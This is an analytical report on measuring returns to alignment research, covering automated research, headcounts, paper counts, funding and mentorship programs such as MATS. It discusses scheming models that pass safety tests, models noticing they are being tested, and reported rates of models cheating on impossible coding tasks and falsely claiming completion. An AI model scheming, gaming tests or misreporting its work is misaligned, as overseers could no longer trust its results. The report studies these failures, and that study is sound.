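The hardest measure to fake is whether a claim still stands after other people have tried to refute it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that physicists widely believed carried light waves until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to abandon the idea. A panel of physicists in 1880 would probably have given high marks to careful work on the aether.

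A funder can't wait twenty-five years to see which claims survive, and survival is also a biased measure. Claims survive when they are true, but also when nobody checks them. If an agenda hires more people and some of them try to replicate old results, more of its claims will be refuted, and its record will look worse even though its work has improved. Used carelessly, survival therefore makes growth look unproductive, which favors the insight-limited view. Counting attempted refutations alongside survivals would reduce this bias.

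### More output and false confidence

Every measure so far assumes that output would at least be harmless if it could be scored properly. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute dispute this for automated research. They consider a case where the final product is an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden aim. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the system and uses it to help assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue from four premises that the estimate could be badly wrong even if the AIs doing the research are not scheming.

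Alignment claims rest on proxies. Researchers cannot safely test a powerful AI by putting it where it could do serious harm, so they use honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes of a model's internals, then judge how much they can infer from the results about the real system. The evidence on benchmarks supports this premise, as does *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which states that its tests of ten known failures are only proxies for misalignment in deployment.

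The premise is stronger for future systems than for present ones. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. A commenter who works on verifying physical AI systems said that engineers can measure part of the problem by listing the situations that matter and checking how many the tests have covered, but conceded that this does not show whether a proxy is relevant to alignment.

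Errors are hard to spot. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to check for, such as naming a file scheming_test.py and so revealing to the model under test that it is being tested. As evidence that models already make serious errors, Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished such a task in 29% of samples.

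People caught these errors, so they are evidence that errors are common but not that people can't detect them. Carlsmith is more optimistic, at least about alignment work that resembles normal science, which he thinks people have a good record of evaluating. He also expects that automating this part would help researchers test ways of evaluating the rest. *Automation collapse*, a forum discussion, points out that nobody yet has a well-developed argument that people can recognise correct automated safety work. This premise is currently a reasonable forecast with little direct measurement behind it. Bowkis and colleagues propose a test in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them.

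Errors are correlated. Agents that share weights and training data may make the same mistake in every paper, and human reviewers share biases too. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a model that isn't scheming passes every test, that a scheming model passes each test half the time, and that the two possibilities start out equally likely. After ten passes on independent tests, the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case a scheming model passes everything. The same ten passes leave a probability of about 9.2%, and ninety more papers, each reporting another pass, would lower it only to 9.1%. A single study that confirmed the theory would instead lower it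 to 0.1%.

The logic is sound, and it also applies to human research. A commenter compared it to the models that banks used before 2008 to price bundles of mortgages, which took their correlations from a period when house prices had only risen. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how correlated AI researchers' errors are compared with those of human researchers. Their argument that AI researchers' errors are more correlated is plausible, but nobody can yet say by how much.

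**Iteration cannot correct the errors in time.** Physicists could correct their mistake about the aether by running another experiment, but a developer who wrongly deploys a scheming AI may not get a second attempt. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* makes a similar point and questions whether "looks like good alignment research to human evaluators" is a wise target to optimise for. It treats whether researchers can find safer and fairly direct feedback as a crux. Researchers can still iterate on weaker models, so the premise depends on how well lessons from those models carry over to stronger ones, which Bowkis and colleagues list as an open problem.

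If all four premises hold, more papers could raise a developer's confidence without making the system any safer. One reader of the paper objected that people would notice the unreliable work and trust AI-generated results less. Millions of AI-generated papers might then be only as persuasive as thousands of human ones, and the main harm would be lost productivity instead of false confidence. This seems right if people know roughly how much less to trust the work. In the ten-paper example they wouldn't know this, because each paper could look sound and the flaw would lie in what the papers share. Either way, a funder who counted papers would greatly overstate the returns to adding automated researchers.

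### One result and two verdicts

These disputes are all between people who want the same thing from the research, and the hardest cases are those where people want different things. Suppose an oversight team has two AI models debate the answers to questions from QuALITY, and judges who have not read the texts pick the right answer 85% of the time instead of 70%.

Bowkis and colleagues consider scalable oversight one of the two leading candidates for training AI to do research that people cannot check. A reader who agrees would call the result central, because it suggests that a poorly informed judge can get the truth out of better-informed systems. Ren and colleagues regard QuALITY as a capability test, and they describe many of the methods built on such data as repackaged ways of making models more capable. A reader who agrees with them would accept the same 85% figure but call the result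 irrelevant to safety.

Bowkis and colleagues would give only partial credit to a debate result on QuALITY, because its questions have known answers and existing debate methods cannot combine uncertain pieces of evidence that share the same flaws. Ren and colleagues mainly object that current evaluations do not separate a safety benefit from general capability. The disagreement depends on whether debate's help on questions with an answer key carries over to questions without one, and whether a more capable judge would do just as well without debate.

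An experiment could address this by using tasks that an expert can check and a non-expert cannot, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest. If non-experts who watched a debate caught errors that they missed with an ordinary assistant of equal capability, the objection of Ren and colleagues would be much weaker. Until someone has that result, a panel rating the agenda will contain people from both camps, and averaging their ratings can mislead.

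Suppose a group produces ten oversight results and ten defences against jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules) each year. It doubles its staff and assigns all the new people to oversight, so it now produces twenty oversight results and ten defences. For simplicity, suppose also that one camp of researchers counts only the oversight results and the other only the defences.

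| Standard | Output before | Output after | Implied elasticity for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only oversight results count | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| Only jailbreak defences count | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Average of the two camps | 10 | 15 | 0.58 |

Nobody on the panel believes that output rose by the average figure of 50%. A funder who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that the newcomers had duplicated one another's work or run short of compute. The average also depends on who sits on the panel. If three-quarters of the raters counted only defences, it would fall from 50% to 25% for the same research.

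Ordinary statistical corrections miss reviewers who are biased against one kind of work. The model that Cortes and Lawrence fitted to conference scores corrects for a reviewer who is harsh to everyone. A reviewer who is harsh only to oversight papers looks normal on average, so the model counts those low scores as personal opinion, along with the noise. The panel's organiser could instead ask reviewers, before they see any papers, what kinds of result would count as progress, group them by their answers, and report a separate return for each group. If the returns are close, the funder can act without settling what alignment research is for. If they are as far apart as 1 and 0, the funder has to choose a standard and can say openly which one it used.

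## Headcount, funding and paper counts in interpretability and oversight

A funder who has chosen a standard for progress still needs to know how many people, chips and dollars went into an agenda each year. For alignment research, the public figures come mostly from forum posts based on staff pages, conference papers and grant announcements. Most of these figures are rising fast, but dividing one growth rate by another does not by itself measure returns.

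### How many people

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the whole technical AI safety field, which includes interpretability and scalable oversight, grew from about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. The exponential curve he fitted to the years since 2010 grows by 21% a year.

McAleese listed 70 organisations and the year each one started. He looked at each group's team page, its members on LinkedIn and its research output, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at its FTEs. For earlier years he assumed that every organisation had always been its present size, so his estimate gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in every year from 2010. A commenter who was around the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people in the world were doing safety research then. McAleese's method gives about 50 for that year, and he agreed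 that this was too high.

The doubling since 2022 is also uncertain. The figure of 300 comes from a 2022 post in which McAleese used a shorter list of groups and assumed that each had started with one person and grown steadily to its size at the time. His newer list totals 386 for 2022 and 604 three years later, an increase of 56%.

Several readers thought the present total was too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, compared with McAleese's figure of 30. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that it had the equivalent of 18 full-time technical staff, compared with McAleese's 10. He also pointed out that the list leaves out Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without using the label. He acknowledged that the list also overcounts somewhat, since not everyone at a safety organisation works on safety, but he expected the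 undercounting to be larger.

Another reader noticed that McAleese's revisions always raise the totals for past years, and inferred that the true current figure is probably 50 to 100% higher than today's total, or 900 to 1,200 people. But part of the upward revision came from a new assumption that groups had always been their present size, which weakens the inference.

McAleese's table lists ten interpretability organisations with a total of 122 FTEs. Six of them started in 2024 and account for 57, mostly at Goodfire (29) and Transluce (15). The total is rough because the table puts each organisation in a single category. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, although the company also studies deception and other safety problems. None of Google DeepMind's 30 do, although McAleese mentions its interpretability team. The first error raises the total and the second lowers it,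 but the table doesn't show which is larger.

McAleese groups scalable oversight with adversarial robustness and jailbreaks in a miscellaneous category rather than giving it its own. The organisations in that category, including all of Google DeepMind, have about 190 active FTEs in total. The table does not show how many researchers work on oversight, so it cannot be used to calculate a return on them.

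### How many papers

The best series of paper counts covers the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Its compilers used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards. The model classed 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety papers and assigned each of these to a subfield.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
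|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, before NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Interpretability is the largest subfield, with 657 papers over the whole period. Scalable oversight has 164. Adversarial robustness was the largest in the early years, until interpretability overtook it in 2023.

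Conference papers are only part of what these agendas produce, so counting them alone could mislead a funder about productivity. The series contains just nine papers on AI control, which studies how to use an AI safely even if it is working against its supervisors, although Redwood Research has worked on that agenda for years. Anthropic puts much of its interpretability work on its website. Over the eight years, the compilers found Google DeepMind among the affiliations on 107 safety papers and Anthropic on 51. Using McAleese's FTEs, that is nearly three times as many papers per safety researcher at DeepMind. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which includes blog posts, instead lists 21 outputs for Anthropic and 14 for DeepMind. Arb Research acknowledges that its list mostly captures work on problems already clear enough to write a paper about.

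Paper counts depend even more on the definition of a safety paper than on the venue. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a forum history of the field, searched preprints for safety phrases and counted each match once. It found 427 papers in 2022 and 3,813 in 2025 alone. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 350 known papers, followed their citations, and ended with close to 4,000 papers since 2020, most of which its compiler considers insubstantial.

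The Emerging Technology Observatory's research almanac, which tracks research output by country, uses a far broader definition. Its page on *AI safety* counts 11,829 articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024. The yearly number grew by 66% over that period, while the number of safety papers at the three conferences grew 41-fold. The almanac's figure for Chinese authors grew by 365%. The observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that safety makes up 2% of all AI research.

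### An elasticity of four

Between 2022 and 2025, safety papers at the three conferences rose 15.5-fold, from 48 to 744, while McAleese's headcount doubled. For changes this large, the elasticity is the ratio of their logarithms, ln 15.5 ÷ ln 2, or about 4. If this were the return to added researchers, a group that grew from ten people to twenty would publish about 15.5 times as many papers. Researchers can help one another enough to push an elasticity above 1, but it is hard to imagine a group where it reaches 4.

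Part of the growth in safety papers came from the growth of the conferences, which accepted 2.45 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If safety had only kept its share, it would have had about 118 papers in 2025. Its share grew 6.3-fold, and using that figure instead of the growth in paper count reduces the elasticity to 2.7.

Counting researchers whom McAleese missed could lower the elasticity further. If 300 was right for 2022 but the field had 1,200 people in 2025, the top of the range that McAleese's reader suggested, then headcount quadrupled and the elasticity halves to 2. If McAleese missed the same proportion of people in both years, the elasticity stays at 4. If he missed a larger proportion in 2022, it rises, as it does when his newer list replaces the old estimate.

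| Measure of papers | Headcount, 2022 to 2025 | Growth in papers | Growth in headcount | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers | 386 to 604 | 15.5× | 1.56× | 6.1 |
| Conference papers | 300 to 600 | 15.5× | 2× | 4.0 |
| Conference papers | 300 to 1,200 | 15.5× | 4× | 2.0 |
| Preprints with safety phrases | 300 to 600 | 8.9× | 2× | 3.2 |
| Share of conference papers | 300 to 600 | 6.3× | 2× | 2.7 |
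| Share of conference papers | 300 to 1,200 | 6.3× | 4× | 1.3 |

Even a perfect headcount of the safety organisations would leave out the people who wrote most of the safety papers, which is a larger problem than errors in the count. The conference series includes a search of each safety paper's first page and acknowledgments for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. The search found at least one of these in 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text could be retrieved, and in five of the nine papers from 2019. Papers with such a link therefore grew 30-fold while all safety papers grew 106-fold. The compilers think the search misses about a tenth of affiliations, which is far too few to change this pattern.

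Some interpretability papers by outsiders probably belong in the return because they took up topics that the dedicated groups had opened, which supports the high elasticity. But ChatGPT's release in late 2022 drew a great many researchers to language models, and some of them would have written about safety whatever the dedicated groups did. An author who used to write about robustness may also now mention language-model safety in the abstract, and so enter the count without changing subject. The series cannot separate these effects from the work of the 600 people in McAleese's table.

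None of these datasets records compute either, so some of the apparent return to researchers may come from cheaper computing and better models.

### Interpretability on its own

The calculation looks more promising for a single agenda, since the people and the papers should match better. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts, by year, the preprints that mention mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders or probing (training a simple classifier on a model's internals). The 2025 count is 657, coincidentally the same as the number of interpretability papers at the three conferences over eight years.

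The table below compares this count with two versions of McAleese's interpretability headcount. The third column uses his current assumption that every group has always been its present size, and the fourth uses his 2022 assumption that each group started with one person and grew steadily.

| Year | Interpretability preprints | FTEs if groups were always their present size | FTEs if groups grew steadily |
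|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 81 | 57 | 13 |
| 2023 | 125 | 65 | 29 |
| 2024 | 257 | 122 | 53 |
| 2025 | 657 | 122 | 122 |

The elasticity between 2022 and 2025 depends on a guess about how quickly ten organisations hired. It is 2.8 under the current assumption and 0.9 under the old one, with the same papers and 2025 headcount in both cases. Under the current assumption, papers per FTE rise from 1.4 to 5.4, which looks like a near quadrupling of productivity. Under the old one, they vary between 4.4 and 6.4 with no clear trend, which looks like roughly constant returns.

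Steady growth is probably more accurate for a company such as Anthropic, which was founded in 2021 and cannot have had 40 interpretability researchers from the start. It is less plausible for a university group that a professor may have run for years before the date in the table. The constant-size assumption also gives an absurd, infinite elasticity for 2025. No interpretability group in the table started that year, so the headcount stays at 122 while the number of papers rises 2.6-fold.

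Researchers often start work on a topic before the phrase that later names it becomes common, so paper counts based on keyword searches miss early papers and exaggerate growth. The *Genealogy* therefore recommends relying on the shape of its curves more than the absolute numbers. University researchers outside the ten organisations wrote many of the preprints, so even 0.9 may be too high for the organisations themselves.

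### Money

Funding is easier to total than headcount, but the total depends on which money is counted. The *Genealogy* found only $1.04 million in itemized grants for interpretability, and calculated that the agenda had produced about 37 times as many papers as the field's average would predict for that sum. This ratio mostly reflects spending missing from grant records, rather than an extraordinary return on grants. At $250,000 a year per researcher, $1.04 million pays one person for about four years, and McAleese counted 122 people. Company payrolls and investors cover nearly all of the difference. Goodfire alone raised $50 million from investors, which the *Genealogy* excludes from its grant totals because investors expect a return.

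Scalable oversight has the opposite mismatch, with grants ahead of papers. This is also partly an artefact, since the *Genealogy* lists "scalable oversight" among the phrases that appear in preprints later than the work they describe.

The longest record for a single funder is that of Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It spent $81.7 million on technical safety in 2021 and about $28 million in 2024, according to the *Genealogy*. Safety papers at the three conferences rose from 31 to 370 over the same period. This implies an even stranger elasticity of −2.3, which taken literally means that halving the grants would multiply the number of papers by about five.

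The two spending figures come from different counting methods. Open Philanthropy put its 2024 spending at about $50 million, while Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for that year because it includes security and fieldbuilding (training and supporting new researchers). With the $168 million figure, the elasticity becomes about +3.4. Estimates of this one funder's 2024 spending thus range from $28 million to $168 million, and the choice of estimate determines whether grants seem to raise or lower the number of papers.

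### Sudden changes in funding and compute

Some of these problems shrink when an input changes suddenly for reasons unrelated to how promising the research is. If a donor goes bankrupt and the groups it funded publish less than similar groups with other donors, the loss of funding probably caused the difference. Alignment research has had several sudden changes, but none came with the records needed for such a comparison.

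The clearest case of a funding change with a cause unrelated to the research is the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had given $18.7 million to named AI safety recipients between February and August of that year, and some of them later had to return money. The number of safety papers at the three conferences still rose from 48 in 2022 to 101 in 2023.

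The FTX money may still have been useful, since outsiders wrote many of the papers and some recipients had other donors. Redwood Research, for example, received $6.6 million from FTX in 2022, but also $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy that year and $5.3 million the next. A proper comparison would need each recipient's output before and after FTX's collapse, but the *Genealogy* records recipients only in free-text notes.

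#### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was promised 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, would probably be the best case study of a large change in compute if the terms of the promise were clear. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the share. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with the remaining 14 to 17% in the fourth. Under the last reading, the team, which lasted ten months, could have received very little without OpenAI formally breaking its word. The base was also fixed in July 2023, so the promised amount would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company bought more chips.

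Kahn's report also gives no figure for the compute the team did get. Without that figure, nobody can calculate an elasticity, even if they measure the research carefully.

Five sources told Kahn that the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman and then reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team, had voted to fire Altman, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its chips. This drop in compute is close to a natural experiment, because the boardroom fight that caused it had no connection with the quality of the team's ideas.

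But the same fight removed Sutskever from the research. According to Kahn's sources, he had no access to the team's work after that November and played no role in directing it. The team lost compute and a leading scientist at the same time, so a shortage of compute or a shortage of ideas could explain a later slowdown equally well. One source also disputed the timing, saying the compute problems had been there from the start.

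Kahn cites a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one as an example of the team's output. The paper studies weak-to-strong supervision, in which a stronger model learns only from a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. It came out a month after the boardroom fight, so the team must have done most of the work before the fight. This line of research continued after the team ended, and Wen and colleagues later gave the same kind of problem to their automated researchers.

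A count of papers would record this as one publication from about 25 people, which badly understates a paper that opened a new line of work. It would also omit the more ambitious projects that a lack of compute prevented, according to one of Kahn's sources. Those projects may have been excellent, or they may have failed even with ample compute.

When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, it reassigned the remaining members within the company. The *Genealogy* describes this as the loss of scalable oversight's main institutional backer, though it adds that researchers took up the team's goals in other projects. McAleese's headcount doesn't show the change because it uses his 2025 estimate for OpenAI, 15 FTEs, for every year since 2016. The Superalignment team alone had about 25 people in 2024. The number of safety papers at the three conferences doubled again in 2025, but it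 would probably have done so even if OpenAI had kept the team.

#### Open Philanthropy's call for proposals

Recent funding surges are well documented, but their results have hardly had time to appear. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited applications for technical safety research in 21 areas and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. At $250,000 per researcher per year, that would pay for 160 researcher-years, more than a quarter of McAleese's estimate for the whole field. Seven of the areas concerned the transparency of models, including tests of whether interpretability helps with realistic tasks. The funder also asked for experiments that try to break oversight methods such as debate.

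Initial applications closed on 15 April 2025. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer each one within two weeks and to decide on full proposals within about two months of receiving them, so most of the money would have reached researchers in the summer or later. Projects were to last between six months and two years. The programme can therefore have produced very few of the 744 conference papers from 2025, and most of its papers should appear from 2026 onwards.

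Even then, it will be hard to tell what effect the funding had. Grants could pay for salaries, cloud computing or access to commercial models, so a rise in output would not show whether people or compute had been scarce. The funder also wanted interpretability researchers to look beyond sparse autoencoders, which it called the most widely studied approach, and it set a high bar for entirely new agendas. Good results may therefore be partly due to the choice of topics, which in the production function would raise A, the productivity of effort, without changing L or K.

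The applications might be more informative than the papers. Open Philanthropy described the programme as "partly an experiment to inform us about the demand for funding", and said it could spend substantially more if the proposals were good enough. If there were many more strong proposals than $40 million could fund, that would suggest that a lack of money had been holding back people who were ready to work. If good proposals ran out before the money did, the shortage would be of researchers or ideas, which more money alone would not fix.

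#### The UK's Alignment Project and the surge of 2026

The Alignment Project, a grant programme of the UK AI Security Institute, accounts for about $34 million of the roughly $159 million that the *Genealogy* attributes to the institute and its predecessor. The other $125 million is the original taskforce's stated budget of £100 million, converted at the *Genealogy*'s exchange rate. The *Genealogy* also warns that part of the $34 million may overlap with money it records from OpenAI and Schmidt. Counting the whole $159 million as spending on alignment research would overstate the input more than fourfold, and so understate the return on whatever the programme eventually produces.

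These sums are small compared with later commitments. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone. The August commitments would pay about 1,400 researchers for a year, more than twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole technical field. Either the field will grow very quickly, or much of the money will go to things other than researchers' time, such as compute. Comparing dollars with papers later would not show which had happened.

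## Mentorship programs as evidence

Mentorship programs come closer to a controlled addition of researchers than any of the funding surges. Two or three times a year, they assign a known number of newcomers to named agendas on known dates, and someone usually counts the resulting papers. In the winter of 2023–24, 52% of the final presentations at the largest program, MATS, featured interpretability. If an extra researcher speeds up interpretability, a few dozen arriving at once should have a detectable effect.

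### How the programs work

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) runs full-time fellowships of ten to twelve weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London. Fellows apply to "streams," each organised around a research agenda and led by one or more mentors. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, fellows meet a mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS employee who helps keep the project moving. In one large stream, dozens of researchers pitch projects at the start, and fellows try some out for about a week before stating their preferences. Promising fellows can apply for an extension of six to twelve months. In 2026, each fellow gets a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 compute budget.

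SPAR (Supervised Program for Alignment Research) is part-time and remote. Mentees work five to twenty hours a week for three months, and mentors choose to give two to ten. It initially set a lower bar for mentors than MATS did, on the view that graduate students and some MATS scholars could mentor. It grew from about a dozen projects in spring 2023 to more than 130 in spring 2026.

The Anthropic Fellows program started in 2025 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, and Anthropic hoped that each would be first or joint first author of a paper. The program now lasts four months and has taken more than 200 people since it started. Anthropic researchers pitch the projects, and fellows get about $15,000 a month for compute.

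All of these programs add compute and mentoring along with researchers. A MATS fellow gets a little over $4,000 of compute a month, and an Anthropic fellow gets more than three times as much. Both also take up a senior researcher's time. Any rise in output is therefore a return to all three inputs combined, and the work the mentor would otherwise have done counts against it.

### Surveys and publication records

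In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of about 157 responded (46%). Of those who responded, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Sixty-eight percent had published alignment research, though the most common kind of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong.

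A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 respondents. It was opt-in, and MATS gives no response rate. The results appear in MATS (2026), a long analysis of how MATS selects fellows. Its reliability depends partly on who wrote it, but it names no author and is marked only "Generated 2026-05-10." It uses MATS's internal data, and remarks such as "Saved to project memory" suggest that an AI agent did much of the work and wrote it up.

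Its commentary sometimes contradicts its numbers. According to the summary of the 2025 survey, alumni credited connections and a stronger résumé more than new skills, but the table beside it shows 32 mentions of skills, 30 of the résumé and 24 of connections. The employer table places all 18 respondents from one group at a frontier lab and 94% of the same people at an AI safety organisation. The categories may overlap, but a coding error seems more likely. The simple counts of fellows and papers seem safer to use than the commentary or the employer table.

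The publication figures below come from MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, another part of the same analysis. It groups fellows by the last phase they attended, separating those who stopped after the main program from those who went on to the extension.

| Cohort | Stopped after main program | Share with a paper | Went on to extension | Share with a paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
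| Winter 2023–24 | 26 | 54% | 25 | 76% |
| Summer 2024 | 42 | 62% | 33 | 94% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 27 | 70% | 46 | 80% |
| Summer 2025 | 21 | 48% | 75 | 63% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 87 | 14% | – | – |

The numbers drop in the last two rows mostly because later fellows had less time to publish. Fellows from summer 2024 had had about two years, and those from winter 2025–26 about six months.

MATS claims over 500 researchers, more than 160 papers and more than 7,800 citations for the whole program since late 2021, or roughly one paper for every three researchers. The results in the table look better, partly because a paper with three fellows among its authors counts for all three. Anthropic's fellows published at a higher rate. More than 80% of the first cohort produced papers, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, and more than 65% of all fellows so far have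 done so.

### What fellows produce and what the program causes

These published figures all describe the average output of fellows. A funder wants to know how much of that output the program caused and, when deciding whether to expand it, how much the next fellow would add. Suppose a hundred fellows publish seventy papers, of which forty would have appeared without the program. The average output is 0.7 papers per fellow, of which the program caused only 0.3. If the ten fellows who narrowly got in account for one of the thirty extra papers, the marginal fellow adds 0.1 papers.

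Selection accounts for part of the gap. In the summer 2024 cohort, 94% of the fellows who continued into the extension had a paper, compared with 62% of those who stopped. The extra months of funding and mentoring must have helped, but to get into the extension, fellows needed a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and usually outside funding. MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants on these grounds for the spring 2024 extension. Many of those accepted probably already had a paper well under way, and the table doesn't separate that head start from the benefit of the extra time.

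The same problem arises at admission. In the two most recent cohorts, the best predictor of whether a fellow would publish was the reviewers' score for the applicant's earlier publications. Fellows would also have had other things to do without the program. When asked in 2023 what they might have done without MATS, half of the scholars selected independent research, 46% selected studying on their own, and 41% selected a job at a tech company.

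Asking alumni what the program caused doesn't solve this. In the 2024 survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Only 68% of respondents had published anything, so the 78% must refer to the people with publications. MATS doesn't separate the two answers, and "possibly" could mean only a small chance. Another 24% said that MATS brought the publication forward, but for more than half of them the gain was six months or less. One alumnus wrote that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS." A founder is likely to know where he met his colleagues, but less likely to know whether someone else would have started a similar group a year later.

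Survey non-response can change the results substantially. About 49 of the 72 respondents in 2024 had published, but 85 alumni didn't answer. The true share could be anywhere from 31%, if none of those 85 had published, to 85%, if all of them had.

The 2025 survey can be roughly checked against MATS's record of papers, which also covers people who did not respond. All ten respondents from the winter 2023–24 cohort reported a publication, but MATS found papers for only 33 of the 51 fellows it tracked, or 65%. Alumni may have counted forum posts that MATS left out. For the next two cohorts the two sources nearly agree, at 74% and 76% for summer 2024 and 73% and 77% for the following winter, although MATS had several more months to find papers.

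The 2024 report counted one of its 72 respondents as working on AI capabilities. A correction adds that two more alumni doing such work answered in September, too late for the statistics. MATS notes that other alumni also answered late, so adding only these two would overstate the share working on capabilities.

Credit for papers written with mentors is even harder to assign. Mentors usually propose the project, and when MATS asked them what they gained, one of the most common answers was "advancing my particular projects." Without a fellow, a mentor might have dropped the project, done it a year later or given it to a colleague, so the fellow's contribution could be a whole paper, a year's speed-up or close to nothing, respectively. Anthropic posts its fellows' papers on its own alignment blog, including one on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from data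 that seem unrelated to them. Adding the program's papers to the company's counts such work twice.

### The marginal fellow

In comments on its summer 2023 program, MATS staff found it plausible that the top one to five scholars were responsible for most of the impact. If reviewers can recognise those scholars in advance, the program has already admitted them, and each extra place goes to someone much weaker. If they can't, each extra scholar is another draw from the same distribution, with about the same expected impact as the average one.

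For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS replaced separate reviews by each stream with a centralized review. A language model screened about 2,200 applications and then graded those that passed. On the empirical research track, research skills made up half the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. About 600 applicants advanced to the streams, which ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list.

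The score did predict which applicants mentors would want. When an applicant ranked by at least one stream was compared with an applicant ranked by none, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time. That figure is high partly because the streams mostly didn't see applicants with low scores. Among the finalists alone, it was 68%.

Predicting who would do well once admitted was much harder. Across three earlier cohorts, information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings of their fellows. Results on a standard coding test predicted who got in but were almost unrelated to those ratings. Taken at face value, this means the 121st applicant would have done about as well as the 100th, and a larger program would lose little quality.

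This evidence calls for caution because MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, and correlations shrink when everyone in the sample is already strong. The ratings also mostly measure a single overall impression. SPAR says the difference between accepted and rejected applicants "can be small", but it says so in a note consoling people it had turned down. Comparing applicants just above and just below an admission cut-off would give better evidence.

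The lower publication rate among Anthropic's later fellows may not reflect diminishing returns. If the first cohort had fifteen people, of whom 80% published, the other 185 or so published at a rate of about 64%. The program has since become two months shorter, and the latest fellows have had little time to finish papers. The first cohort is also so small that one more or one fewer fellow publishing would change its rate by about seven points.

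### Whether mentors are the scarce input

Ryan Kidd, now co-executive director of the mentorship program MATS, argued in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023) that alignment lacks "research leads," people with their own account of how AI could go wrong and what research would help. In his view, contributors and engineers are fairly easy to train or hire, and they speed up existing projects, whereas another lead allows another project to run alongside them.

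Kidd's memo supports this with two cases. Redwood Research shrank partly because it couldn't train or hire more research managers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, had long frozen hiring but took on five people immediately after one new lead joined. The second case is suggestive because little else seems to have changed, but a new lead also brings a new agenda, so the case fits a shortage of ideas equally well.

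Later accounts mostly agree. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025 and concluded that a shortage of senior people able to supervise others was a major bottleneck for technical organisations. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) also calls research management a substantial bottleneck. But that article reports a conversation with Kidd, who also guided the interview study, so the two sources are not really independent, though 80,000 Hours says other leaders tell it much the same. MATS also has an interest in the claim because it offers mentorship.

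Other MATS findings point in a different direction. In 2024, MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* reported that safety teams at the big AI companies had a large backlog of experiments and wanted experienced people to run them, which is an ordinary labour shortage. In the 2025 interviews, some larger organisations could supervise more people but couldn't get permission to hire them.

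Cohort sizes offer a way to test the claim. Between winter 2023–24 and summer 2026, the number of MATS fellows nearly doubled, from 63 to 120, while the number of mentors rose fivefold, from 20 to 100. The table shows how quality-adjusted output should change in three extreme cases, each with a different input alone determining growth.

| What is scarce | Total output | Output per fellow | Output per mentor |
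|---|---|---|---|
| Mentors | ×5 | ×2.6 | unchanged |
| Fellows' time | ×1.9 | unchanged | ×0.4 |
| A missing idea | unchanged | ×0.5 | ×0.2 |

If compute were the limit and each fellow's budget stayed the same, the results would match the second row, so this comparison cannot distinguish a shortage of junior researchers from a shortage of compute.

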